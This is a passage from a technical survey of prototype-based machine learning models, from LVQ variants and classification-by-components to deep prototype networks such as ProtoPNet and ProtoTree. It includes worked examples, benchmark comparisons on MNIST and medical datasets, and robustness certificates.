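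In the theorem, the number of centres can grow. If the centres are fixed at (0, 0) and (4, 0), for example, the points (2, 1) and (2, −1) are equally far from both, so any function of the distances has the same value at the two points. A third centre off the line would separate them, but Ismayilova and Ismayilov show that no fixed, finite set of centres is enough to approximate every continuous function, even if each centre has many units.

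These theorems are weak evidence that prototype models can replace neural networks in practice. Ordinary networks are universal approximators too, and *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) mentions that universal approximation theorems exist even for networks with a single neuron. The theorems for prototype models also don't establish how many prototypes a task requires or whether training will find them. The number matters for interpretability because a model that stores a million cases may be consistent but has too many for a doctor to read through.

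### The distance

Changing the distance can reduce the number of prototypes, but only if it changes the shape of the borders. Using GMLVQ's single relevance matrix is equivalent to transforming the data linearly, so the borders stay piecewise linear, the cells stay convex and the product of ten signs still requires 1,024 prototypes. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between features, bends the borders, but Hajnal and colleagues note that their bound for paired features also holds for this distance.

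Biehl and colleagues describe a more flexible version of GMLVQ in which each class or each prototype has its own relevance matrix. The squared terms in the two distances then no longer cancel, and the borders become quadratic curves such as ellipses and hyperbolas. For the two-marker version of the sign problem, two prototypes are now enough instead of four. Place both at (0, 0) and use these distances:

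- to the healthy prototype, ½(x₁ − x₂)²
- to the ill prototype, ½(x₁ + x₂)²

The second minus the first is 2x₁x₂, so the healthy prototype is closer exactly when the product is positive. The model makes no errors, but showing a doctor its prototypes would be useless because they are the same point and all the information is in the matrices. The matrices can also be large, with 614,656 entries each for MNIST's 784 pixels. With three or more markers, two prototypes are again too few, because a quadratic border can't contain three different planes.

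Tangent distance is a compromise between one shared matrix and a full matrix for each prototype. It replaces the prototype point w with a flat surface through w and measures the distance to the closest point on it:

d_T(x) = the smallest value of |x − (w + Wθ)| over all θ

The columns of W are directions in which a case can change without becoming less typical of its class. For a handwritten 7, one direction might make the digit more slanted. The numbers in θ set how far to move in each direction. In the two-marker problem, the healthy prototype becomes the line x₁ = x₂ and the ill prototype the line x₁ = −x₂, which gives the two squared distances above. The explanation is now easier to read: the markers deviate in the same direction in healthy patients and in opposite directions in ill patients.

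With 12 directions, an MNIST prototype consists of 13 images, or 10,192 numbers. This is far fewer than a full matrix requires but 13 times as many as an ordinary prototype. The surface also extends without limit, so an extremely slanted 7 could still be at distance zero from it. Saralajew and colleagues describe a variant that prevents this by limiting how far the surface extends from w.

In *A prototype-based model for set classification*, Mohammadi and Ghosh (2024) represent cases, as well as prototypes, as surfaces. They treat a text as a set of word vectors, summarise the set as a flat subspace and compare it with the prototypes. Their distance measure lets them calculate how much each word contributed to the decision.

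### The rule for combining similarities

The nearest-prototype rule uses only the closest prototype of each class, whereas an RBF network can combine evidence from all its centres, which makes it more expressive. Each prototype's cell (the region closer to it than to any other prototype) is convex, so a straight line passes through it at most once. Along that line, the decision of a model with m prototypes can therefore change at most m − 1 times. For m Gaussian units of equal width plus a constant, Bengio and colleagues cite a limit of 2m changes. For example, if both low and high values of a marker indicate illness, one Gaussian unit centred on the normal value is enough, but the nearest-prototype rule needs three prototypes.

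The weights make the decision harder to explain because they can be arbitrarily large. For example, a patient might have a similarity of 0.9 to a typical healthy person and 0.2 to a typical ill one. If the weights are 1 for the healthy person and 10 for the ill one, the weighted scores are 0.9 and 2.0, so the model predicts illness even though the patient is much more similar to the healthy person. Saralajew and colleagues think this is why researchers have rarely used RBF networks for interpretable machine learning.

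#### Evidence from what is missing

Their alternative, classification-by-components (CBC), restricts the weights so that they can be read as probabilities. A component is a prototype without a class label. For each class, every component has a share b of the total evidence, and the shares add up to 1. It also has a requiredness r between 0 and 1, which is high if the component should be present and low if it should be absent. The model gives class c the probability

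p_c(x) = the sum over all components k of b_ck · [r_ck · d_k(x) + (1 − r_ck) · (1 − d_k(x))]

Here d_k(x) is the probability that component k is present in the input, for example e^(−distance/σ). The first term in the brackets rewards the presence of a required component. The second rewards the absence of an unwanted one, which is called negative reasoning.

The clinic's original patient, at (3, 3), is at distance 1 from the healthy prototype and 3 from the ill one. If these prototypes serve as components and σ is 2, the detection probabilities are 0.61 and 0.22. If the healthy class requires the presence of the healthy component and the absence of the ill one, with equal shares, its probability is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.69. More than half of that comes from the patient not resembling the ill prototype. With the requirements reversed, the ill class has a probability of 0.31.

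Expanding the formula gives a weighted sum of the detection probabilities plus a constant, so CBC is an RBF network with restricted weights. Similarly, a model with one prototype per class is a linear classifier with restricted biases.

Saralajew and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why absent features matter. Suppose two classes share four features, and class A has a fifth that class B lacks. If only present features count, and all count equally, a typical case of A scores 5/5 for class A and 4/4 for class B, so the classes tie. If class B can also require the fifth feature to be absent, the case scores only 4/5 for B, and A wins.

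#### The price of an interpretable rule on MNIST

To compare these rules, Saralajew and colleagues trained shallow models on MNIST's handwritten digits. GLVQ had two prototypes for each of the ten digits, and the other models had 20 components or centres. CBC could learn two sets of requirements per digit, to allow for different writing styles. The researchers trained each model five times, without adding altered copies of the images. These are the average test accuracies with squared distances:

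| Rule | Euclidean distance | Tangent distance |
|---|---|---|
| GLVQ (nearest prototype) | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| RBF network, positive evidence only | 77.3% | 92.1% |
| CBC (present and absent components) | 87.4% | 95.9% |
| RBF network, unrestricted weights | 92.2% | 97.8% |

With Euclidean distance, restricting an RBF network to positive shares that add up to 1 lowers its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Both versions were trained with cross-entropy, so this is a fair measure of the restriction's effect. CBC is ten points more accurate than the restricted network, a gain that Saralajew and colleagues attribute to negative reasoning, but it is still five points less accurate than the unrestricted network.

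Tangent distance improves every model and makes the choice of rule matter less. The unrestricted network's lead over GLVQ shrinks from almost 12 points to less than 4, and its lead over CBC shrinks from 5 to 2. Replacing GLVQ's distance therefore helps more than replacing its rule, although the tangent models also have about 13 times as many trainable parameters.

The Euclidean results probably overstate how much accuracy an interpretable rule loses, because the models were also trained differently. CBC used a margin loss, which rewards a gap between the right class and the best wrong one. With a new loss designed for robustness, the restricted model that uses only positive evidence reached 85.8% and CBC reached 87.8%, so negative reasoning added two points instead of ten. When all components shared one width σ, CBC trained with the robustness loss reached 92.5%, slightly more than the unrestricted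 RBF network's 91.9%, so the restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy.

A nearest-prototype classifier can also score higher than GLVQ's 80.5%. The single-layer harmonic model of Baek and colleagues, which picks the nearest of its weight vectors, reached 92.49% with only one vector per digit. GLVQ's two prototypes per digit can represent everything that one can, so its lower result must come from the training. This may be because Saralajew and colleagues clipped the prototypes to valid pixel values after every training step, which keeps them readable as images but restricts their range.

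#### Size on larger images

Size becomes a more serious problem on ImageNet, where one prototype per class requires 150 million numbers, compared with 26 million in ResNet50. Tangent distance with 12 directions would raise the total to almost two billion. CBC can save space by sharing components between classes, but Saralajew and colleagues found large shallow models hard to train because components often converged to the same point.

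### What the restrictions buy: certified robustness

A restricted rule makes it possible to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the decision. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. Moving a case by a length ε changes its distance to any prototype by at most ε. The gap between the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest right one therefore shrinks by at most 2ε, and the decision is safe as long as

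ε < (d⁻ − d⁺)/2

For the patient at (3, 3), the certified distance is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The model would still predict healthy after any change in the patient's markers with a combined length below 1. The actual distance to the border is 1.26, so the certificate is correct but lower than it could be.

Saralajew and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for CBC. If the detection probability is e^(−distance/σ), a change of length ε can multiply or divide it by at most e^(ε/σ). They assume the worst case for the right class and the best case for each wrong one, and solve for the ε at which the two probabilities meet. When only positive evidence counts and all components have the same σ, the result is

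ε = (σ/2) · ln(p_right / p_wrong)

where p_wrong is the probability of the strongest wrong class. For the patient, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.22 if each class looks only at its own component, which again gives ε = 1. The robustness loss mentioned above trains the model to make this guaranteed distance larger.

In the MNIST comparison, the researchers allowed changes of length 1, which is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change all 784 pixels by about 3.6% of the brightness range. For each model, they counted the test images it still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the test images for which it had a certificate. The true robustness lies between these two figures, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed.

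GLVQ with tangent distance had certificates for 63.7% of the images, the most of any model in the comparison, and withstood the attacks on 81.4%. The unrestricted RBF network with tangent distance was 3.7 points more accurate on unaltered images, but it withstood the attacks on slightly fewer, 80.0%, and Saralajew and colleagues could not compute certificates for it.

With Euclidean distance, CBC withstood the attacks on 68.1% of the images, more than GLVQ's 59.6%, but had certificates for only 0.2%, compared with GLVQ's 32.3%. Training with the robustness loss raised CBC's certified share to 15.2%. These shares are low partly because the bound is loose, as the proof for squared distances adds several worst cases that cannot all occur together. With unsquared distances, CBC trained for robustness had certificates for 35.0% of the images, slightly more than GLVQ's 32.4%, but CBC's accuracy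 fell to 83.7%.

These guarantees apply to the space in which the model measures distance. If a neural network first transforms the image, the guarantees cover changes to the network's features, and a small change to the pixels could still change those features a lot.

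## Do shallow prototype models match well-regularised networks on tables and measurements?

Tables and laboratory measurements should suit shallow prototype models better than MNIST's images do, because each feature means something on its own. On small medical datasets, these models are about as accurate as the methods researchers have compared them with, but those were mostly random forests and support vector machines, and rarely well-regularised neural networks. For larger tables, the evidence is indirect because it comes from models that learn a distance measure but keep every training case instead of a few prototypes.

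### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should use the same training cases and the same test cases, because some cases are harder to classify than others. Researchers should also put equal effort into finding good settings for each model, such as the learning rate or the number of prototypes. If they tune the prototype model carefully but leave the network at its default settings, the comparison mostly measures the effect of tuning.

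The network also needs proper regularisation, which can take a lot of work. Kadra and colleagues, whose regularised networks beat XGBoost on 40 tables, used 60% of each table for training, 20% for choosing the settings and 20% for the final test. For each table, an automated search tried up to 760 combinations of regularisation settings and ran for at most four days on 20 processor cores.

Results also vary by chance. If a model classifies 90% of 200 test cases correctly, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so another model that scores 92% may be no better. Repeating the experiment with different splits shows how large this variation is. Kadra and colleagues used only one split per table, so their evidence is strong for the 40 tables together but weak for any single table.

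Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. If 5% of patients have a cancer, a model that never diagnoses it is 95% accurate. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of ill people classified as ill, and specificity, the share of healthy people classified as healthy. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class. Villmann and colleagues describe versions of GLVQ that optimise such measures directly.

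Recent work on LVQ does not always meet these standards. *Implementation of Multi-Matrix Median Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (Bader, Terwey-Scheulen and Zühlke, 2026) tested two versions of LVQ on predicting which of 2,000 industrial customers would buy a certain tool. The new version learned how much weight to give four kinds of information, such as a customer's industry and location, while the older version used weights from an expert. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% for the new version and 64.0% for the old one. This difference was not statistically significant, although the new version found significantly more of the buyers. The new version's weights came from a 200-trial search on the same customers who later served as test cases, while the old version's weights were not tuned this way. The paper did not compare either version with a neural network.

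### The argument from cost

Villmann and colleagues asked in the title of their 2017 review whether LVQ can be an alternative to deep learning. They accept that deep networks frequently achieve comparable or better results, but argue that LVQ needs little computation and is easy to interpret. The designer fixes the number of prototypes in advance, so the memory and computing time are known before anyone builds the device. This matters for sensors and driver-assistance systems, where they would prefer a small model with perhaps slightly lower but still acceptable performance.

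A GMLVQ model with 15 features and one prototype for each of two classes has 30 prototype coordinates and a relevance matrix with 225 entries, while the networks of Kadra and colleagues have about two million weights. Experiments are needed to determine how much accuracy the smaller model loses.

### Small biomedical datasets

Many of these experiments use medical data, where patients are few, some diseases are rare and records have gaps. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) compares GMLVQ with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary between classes depends on selected training cases called support vectors. The data were 32 steroid measurements from each of 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 malignant and 102 benign. Both models could leave the least certain cases unclassified. Their accuracy on the remaining patients was comparable over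 1,000 random splits of the data. The SVM used 31 support vectors on average, and GMLVQ used two prototypes.

Ghosh, Baranowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Modeling and Visualization of Biomedical Data*, worked on a harder problem with seven classes. They had urine measurements from 829 healthy people and 178 patients with one of six inborn disorders of steroid production. They calculated all 496 pairwise ratios of 32 steroids because absolute levels vary a lot with age and sex. They also replaced GMLVQ's distance with one based on angles, which compares the pattern of a patient's values and ignores their overall size. Another version outputs a probability for each class.

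The comparison methods included a random forest, which lets many decision trees vote. These are averages over five splits:

| Model | Sensitivity (any disorder) | Balanced accuracy (seven classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 86.2% | 79.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| GMLVQ with the usual distance | 89.4% | 86.2% |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 94.1% | 92.4% |
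| Angle LVQ with probabilities | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| Average of 100 such models, with error costs | 97.8% | 92.9% |

The last model also penalises some errors more than others, with the heaviest penalty for classifying a patient as healthy. Ghosh and colleagues built it by training 100 models from different starting points and averaging their prototypes and relevance matrices. The averaged model still has one prototype per class, whereas a vote among 100 models would leave a doctor with 100 sets of prototypes to read.

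The best LVQ models and the forest are too close to rank. Most of these averages vary by two to four points between splits, and the rarest disorder has only 12 patients, so each test set contains two or three of them. Ghosh and colleagues also list 18 LVQ versions but only one forest, which gives LVQ more chances of a lucky result. The benefit of choosing a suitable distance is more convincing, since an angle-based distance raised balanced accuracy by about five points over ordinary GMLVQ.

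Their second medical dataset, from Cleveland, has 13 features for 164 healthy people and 139 patients with four categories of heart disease. A single probabilistic LVQ model reached a balanced accuracy of 50.2% over the five classes, compared with 33.6% for the best forest. About 12 of the 17 points of difference come from the smallest category, which has 13 patients. Weighting each class by its size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 54% for the LVQ model and 56% for the forest. The LVQ model detected 89% of the patients with heart disease, compared with 74% for the forest, but it recognised only 68% of the healthy people, compared with 86%, so it was not clearly better at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones.

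On artificial data, the forest was better in some conditions. With 900 complete cases for training and validation, both methods had an error rate of about 1%. When 30% of the values were systematically missing, the error rose to 6% for the forest and 14% for angle LVQ. At 60% missing, the two were close again, at 25% and 27%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the forest's advantage to its many trees, and in the hardest setting an averaged LVQ model did come within a point of it (31% against 30%). They did not report results for an averaged model in the setting where the gap was eight points.

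None of these experiments included a neural network. A forest is a strong competitor on tabular data, so keeping up with one is a good sign, but it doesn't show how LVQ would compare with a network tuned like those of Kadra and colleagues.

### A shallow model against a deep network

One biomedical study does use a neural network, P-Net, as its baseline. P-Net is a deep network for prostate cancer whose connections follow known biology, so a gene feeds only into the pathways (chains of interacting molecules) it belongs to. *Biologically-Informed Shallow Classification Learning Integrating Pathway Knowledge* (Voigt, Saralajew and colleagues, 2024) built the same kind of knowledge into GMLVQ.

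Their model receives three numbers for each of 1,573 genes, describing mutations, extra copies and deletions. A matrix Ω turns these 4,719 numbers into 186 pathway values, and the model compares those values with one prototype per class. An unrestricted Ω would have about 878,000 entries to learn. The model fixes an entry at zero wherever the database lists no link between the gene and the pathway, which leaves 1.47% of the entries to learn.

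The task was to distinguish treatment-resistant cancers from primary ones in 1,011 patients. Over 20 training runs, the restricted model reached an average accuracy of 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Three prototypes per class gave 92.1%, so the extra prototypes didn't help. P-Net's accuracy was 83.8%.

Voigt and colleagues' ten-point win over P-Net, a deep network, relies on a figure of 83.8% taken from P-Net's original publication. They did not rerun the network on their own data, which covered the same patients but only the 1,573 genes with complete data, out of 9,229 in the original dataset. Ordinary GMLVQ, which uses no biological knowledge, overfitted badly on their data (98.6% accuracy in training and 86.0% in testing) and still scored slightly higher than P-Net, so 83.8% is probably a weak baseline for these data. A plain, well-regularised network trained on the same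 genes would have been a better one.

The comparison between the two GMLVQ models is more reliable because the same team ran both. Restricting Ω raised test accuracy by almost eight points, so biological knowledge worked as a regulariser. The prototypes lie in the space of pathway values, but Voigt and colleagues concede that the learned mapping from genes to that space is still difficult to interpret.

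### A prospective test on patients

All the studies above tested their models on existing data. The EURINE-ACT study (Bancos, Taylor and colleagues, 2020, *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*) was stricter because it fixed the model first and then recruited patients. The goal was to detect adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer that is curable only if found early. Scans often reveal harmless adrenal tumours by accident, and surgeons remove many of them unnecessarily.

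The researchers trained GMLVQ on 15 urinary steroids from 139 earlier patients, 40 with the carcinoma and 99 with a benign adenoma. A new patient's score depends on the distances to a carcinoma prototype and an adenoma prototype. They tested the model on 2,017 patients from 14 specialist centres in 11 countries, of whom 98 had the carcinoma. The laboratory ran the analysis without knowing the diagnoses, and the treating doctors did not see the results.

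The AUC was 94.6% (95% confidence interval 92.2% to 96.9%). The model rated 83 of the 98 carcinomas as high risk, 13 as moderate and 2 as low. It also rated 157 of the 1,919 other patients as high risk. Tumour size alone (4 cm or more) would have caught 96 carcinomas but raised 392 false alarms. The steroid test had fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, and it worked best when combined with tumour size and the scan. Of the 106 patients with a large tumour, a suspicious scan and a high-risk steroid result, 81 had the carcinoma.

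The results also reveal two limitations:

- Only 35% of the patients with a high-risk result had the carcinoma, although the researchers had set the threshold to make this more than 65%. The same result would imply a probability of about 81% in the training group, where 29% of patients had the carcinoma instead of 5%. A score from a prototype model therefore needs recalibration when the disease is rarer than in the training data.
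- The model rated only 7 of 65 other malignant tumours as high risk. Its training data contained no such tumours, so it had no prototype for them.

EURINE-ACT is good evidence that a model with very few prototypes can work on new patients in many hospitals. Bancos and colleagues compared the model with imaging but not with other learning methods, so it is unknown whether a regularised network trained on the same 139 patients would have found more of the carcinomas.

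### Learning a distance and keeping every case

The tables in Kadra and colleagues' benchmark are more varied, with 452 to 416,188 cases and 4 to 2,001 features, but the benchmark included no prototype models. Among methods with results at that scale, the most similar to prototype models are nearest-neighbour methods that learn their distance measure.

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, revived such a method from 2004, called neighbourhood components analysis (NCA). It gives every stored training case a vote that shrinks with distance:

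vote of case j = e^(−d_j) / (the sum of e^(−d) over all stored cases)

Here d_j is the squared distance between the new case and case j after a learned transformation. Suppose the clinic has stored two healthy patients, at squared distances 1 and 2 from a new patient, and two ill ones, at 2 and 3. The four values of e^(−d) are 0.37, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.05, so the healthy patients have 73% of the vote. During training, the algorithm treats each case in turn as the new one and adjusts the transformation to give more of the vote to cases of the right class.

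The original NCA uses a linear transformation, so its distance has the same form as GMLVQ's. The main difference is that NCA keeps every training case. NCA had a reputation for being less accurate than tree-based methods, partly because of how people trained it. Ye and colleagues replaced the optimiser in a popular software package with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from small random batches of cases. They also allowed the transformation to increase the number of dimensions, and used the weighted vote for predictions as well as for training. With these changes, linear NCA matched the accuracy of an ordinary multilayer network. Poor tuning can therefore make distance-based models look worse than they are, as it can networks.

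The full model, ModernNCA, replaces the linear transformation with a neural network. Each training step uses only a random sample of the stored cases as neighbours, which saves time and acts as a regulariser. On 300 datasets, ModernNCA ranked first for classification. For predicting numbers, it ranked just behind CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. Ranks show how often a method wins but not by how much, so they cannot be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

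Ye and colleagues also write that deep models for tables still struggle to match tree-based methods, which conflicts with the results of Kadra and colleagues. The two teams used different collections of tables, and few researchers spend up to four days searching for the best regularisation for each table. So an ordinary network that ties with linear NCA may be weaker than a thoroughly regularised one.

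#### What happens to the explanation

A model that keeps every case has no short list of prototypes, and every stored case has some influence on every prediction. If a doctor looked at the five patients with the largest votes, and those five had only 10% of the total vote, the other 90% would come from patients whose records the doctor hadn't checked. A hospital would also have to store real patients' data wherever it used the model, whereas a prototype doesn't have to be a copy of anyone's record.

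ModernNCA's neural network also makes the comparison harder to check, because two patients may be close in its internal space without having similar original measurements. TabR, an earlier model that Ye and colleagues built on, retrieves similar cases and combines their labels with information about how they differ from the new case. It then adds the result to an internal description of the new case and passes the sum through another network. Showing the retrieved cases would therefore only partly explain a prediction.

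### Where the gap is small

The evidence so far suggests that models with a few prototypes come closest to matching well-regularised networks when there are hundreds of cases and experts have already chosen informative measurements, as with steroid profiles. This is plausible because a GMLVQ model with one prototype per class is a linear classifier, and a few hundred cases seldom give a more flexible model enough information to learn a reliably better boundary. Knowledge about the features can help prototype models match networks even when each case has thousands of inputs, as in the prostate cancer study.

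None of these studies compares a short list of prototypes with a well-regularised network on large tables with complicated interactions between features. Even on the small medical datasets, no team trained both kinds of model on the same splits with equal tuning. A fair experiment would run GMLVQ, linear NCA and the networks of Kadra and colleagues on the same tables, with repeated splits and equal tuning time. The difference between GMLVQ and linear NCA would then indicate how much accuracy is lost by keeping only a few prototypes, and the difference between linear NCA and the networks would indicate how much is lost by using a linear distance.

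## How do deep prototype networks reach a decision?

A deep prototype network has two parts. The backbone is an ordinary neural network that turns the input into a list of internal features. The second part compares those features with prototypes and combines the results into a score for each class. Researchers developed this design mainly for images, where the distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of how similar the content is.

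### Why compare inside a network?

Suppose an image contains one vertical stroke, 1 pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels switch off and 20 others switch on, so the squared distance between the two images is 40. The squared distance from either image to a blank image is 20. By this measure, the shifted stroke is more similar to the blank image than to the original stroke.

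A backbone can learn features that hardly change when a stroke moves, but a prototype in its internal space is a list of numbers that people can't view as an image. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) solves this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a digit's 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Each prototype is also a list of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn it into an image too.

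Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

1. the classification error (cross-entropy)
2. the difference between each image and its rebuilt version
3. the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image
4. the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype

The third term keeps the prototypes realistic and the fourth spreads them out. Li and colleagues tested this on the task of recognising the viewing angle of cars in computer-generated pictures. Without the third term, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. When only the fourth was removed, some prototypes were nearly the same. With both terms, the prototypes were cars of one average colour, since colour was irrelevant to the task.

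The digit network has 15 prototypes. For each class, it multiplies the image's distance from each prototype by a learned weight and adds up the results. In one example, an image of a 6 was at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 from the three prototypes that look like a 6, and at least 0.70 from the others. Multiplying the published distances and weights gives a score of about 24 for the digit 6 and 10 for the digit 0, the runner-up. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for that class, so its distance of 0.70 lowered the class's score by 18 points. The network thus classifies largely by elimination, because each wrong class loses points when the image is far from its prototypes.

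This design doesn't extend well to photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic images when trained on natural ones. Li, Rudolf and colleagues add in their overview that accuracy suffers because each prototype has to represent an entire image. Two bird species may differ only in their wing stripes, which have little effect on a comparison of whole photographs.

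### ProtoPNet, step by step

Chen and colleagues' prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, uses part-prototypes, each of which stands for a part of an image, such as a bird's head. It needs no decoder because each finished prototype is the internal representation of a piece of a real training photograph. They tested it on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. The network classifies a photograph in five steps:

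1. The backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. Each patch is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
2. The network calculates the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 patches.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
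5. For each class, it adds up these similarities, multiplied by learned weights. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.21 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Because of the fourth step, a part counts wherever it appears in the photograph, but a second copy adds nothing.

Suppose a small network distinguishes woodpeckers from sparrows, with one head prototype for each. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. In a new photograph, the patch closest to the woodpecker prototype has d² = 0.1, and the patch closest to the sparrow prototype has d² = 1. The scores are:

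- woodpecker: log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40
- sparrow: log(2/1.0001) = 0.69

The network predicts a woodpecker with 85% probability. Its explanation would show the woodpecker prototype next to the matching part of the new photograph, with their similarity of 2.40.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one prototype of its species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to another. With ε = 0.0001, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The network also calculates a total from similarities like these for each of the other 199 species, so the complete explanation of one prediction involves 2,000 prototypes.

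### Training in three stages

Training uses only the species labels, so nobody has to mark where the heads and wings are.

**Stage one** adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of two extra terms. The cluster term, Clst, takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, and averages this over all images. The separation term, Sep, does the same with the prototypes of all other classes, but with a minus sign. If the photograph in the example shows a woodpecker, it contributes 0.1 to Clst and −1 to Sep. Training therefore pulls patches and prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

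This resembles GLVQ, except that GLVQ moves only the prototypes, while ProtoPNet also changes the backbone and so moves the training images themselves.

During this stage, the weights in the last layer stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. In the example, the scores become 2.05 and −0.51, which raises the woodpecker's probability to 93%. The negative weights discourage prototypes that match several species. If a woodpecker prototype also matched sparrows, it would lower the sparrow score on photographs of sparrows and increase the loss.

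**Stage two** is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images of its class.

**Stage three** adjusts only the weights in the last layer. The weights connecting each prototype to classes other than its own start at −0.5, and a penalty on their size pushes them towards 0. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it has no woodpecker parts". The penalty discourages negative weights but does not rule them out, although the survey *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes the final weights as constrained to be positive.

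### What projection does

After stage one, a prototype is usually close to some training patches but identical to none. Projection makes it identical to one of them, so it can be shown as a picture. To make the picture, the software computes the prototype's similarity to every patch of the training photograph that the matching patch came from, and enlarges the resulting 7 × 7 map to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest values.

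Moving a prototype also changes its similarities. If projection increased d² from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, the woodpecker's score would fall from 2.40 to 1.79. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. Suppose each class has m prototypes, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. Then the correct class's score falls by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no wrong class's score rises by more than that.

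This guarantee is weak. Even when δ is almost zero, the bound for ten prototypes is 10 · log 2, or 6.9 points, so the winning class needs a lead of twice that, about 14 points. The proof also assumes that prototypes do not affect the scores of other classes. In practice, projection is safe mainly because the cluster term has already moved patches and prototypes close together.

### What later versions change

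Most later networks keep ProtoPNet's basic structure. *Beyond L₂* (2026) still describes the family by the maximum similarity over all patches, followed by a weighted sum for each class. Four well-known variants change the number of prototypes, the measure of similarity or the way the network combines the evidence. The numbers are for the 200 bird species of CUB:

| Model | Prototypes | Similarity | Decision | Projection |
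|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | Logarithmic, from distance | Weighted sum | Yes |
| ProtoTree | About 200 | e^(−distance) | Decision tree | Yes |
| ProtoPool | 202 | Logarithmic, maximum minus average | Weighted sum | Yes |
| PIP-Net | About 500 | Dot product with softmax | Weighted sum, no negative weights | No |
| ProtoViT | 2,000, with up to four pieces each | Cosine | Weighted sum | Yes |

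#### ProtoTree: one question at a time

A list of 2,000 similarities is too long to read. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree instead. Each branching point has one prototype, and the image goes right with probability e^(−d) and left otherwise, where d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest image patch.

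Suppose the path to the scarlet tanager requires a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. If the image's distances to these three prototypes are 0.1, 0.2 and 2, the probabilities of the required answers are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.86, and the image reaches the leaf at the end of that path with a probability of 64%. During training, every leaf contributes to the prediction in proportion to its probability. After training, the network can use only the most probable path, which gave the same prediction as using all the leaves for 99.9% of test images. An explanation then has about eight steps and never more than nine.

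The tree started with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed the branches whose leaves gave no species a clearly higher probability than the others, which left about 200 prototypes. They needed no cluster or separation term, because an image takes a node's right-hand branch with high probability only if one of its patches is close to that node's prototype. Projection therefore moved the prototypes by only 0.002 on average and did not change accuracy.

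ProtoTree uses negative reasoning, meaning that the absence of a part can lead it to choose a class. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that this can produce uninformative explanations. A tree might identify a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, but many other species lack them too.

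#### ProtoPool: sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPool, a network by Rymarczyk and colleagues, uses fewer prototypes by sharing them between classes. For example, two species of warbler with yellow feathers can share a yellow-feather prototype. Each species has up to ten prototypes from a common pool of 202.

The network must learn which prototype belongs in which slot, but gradient-based training can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly. Each slot therefore starts with a probability of about 0.005 for every prototype in the pool. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually sharpens them until one prototype has a probability close to 1. A further penalty stops a species from filling several slots with the same prototype. During projection, the nearest patch may come from any species that shares the prototype.

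ProtoPool also changes how similarity is calculated. ProtoPNet uses the maximum similarity over all patches, which is high even if every patch resembles the prototype, as can happen with sky or leaves. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity from this maximum, so a prototype that matches every patch equally well scores close to zero. In one example, a prototype for black-and-white striped wings had a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, giving a final similarity of 5.58.

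#### PIP-Net: parts that look alike to people

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, addresses a problem with learning prototypes from class labels. If a class consists of cartoons that contain a sun or a dog, a network trained to match all images in the class to the same prototypes could learn a single prototype for both, even though a sun looks nothing like a dog.

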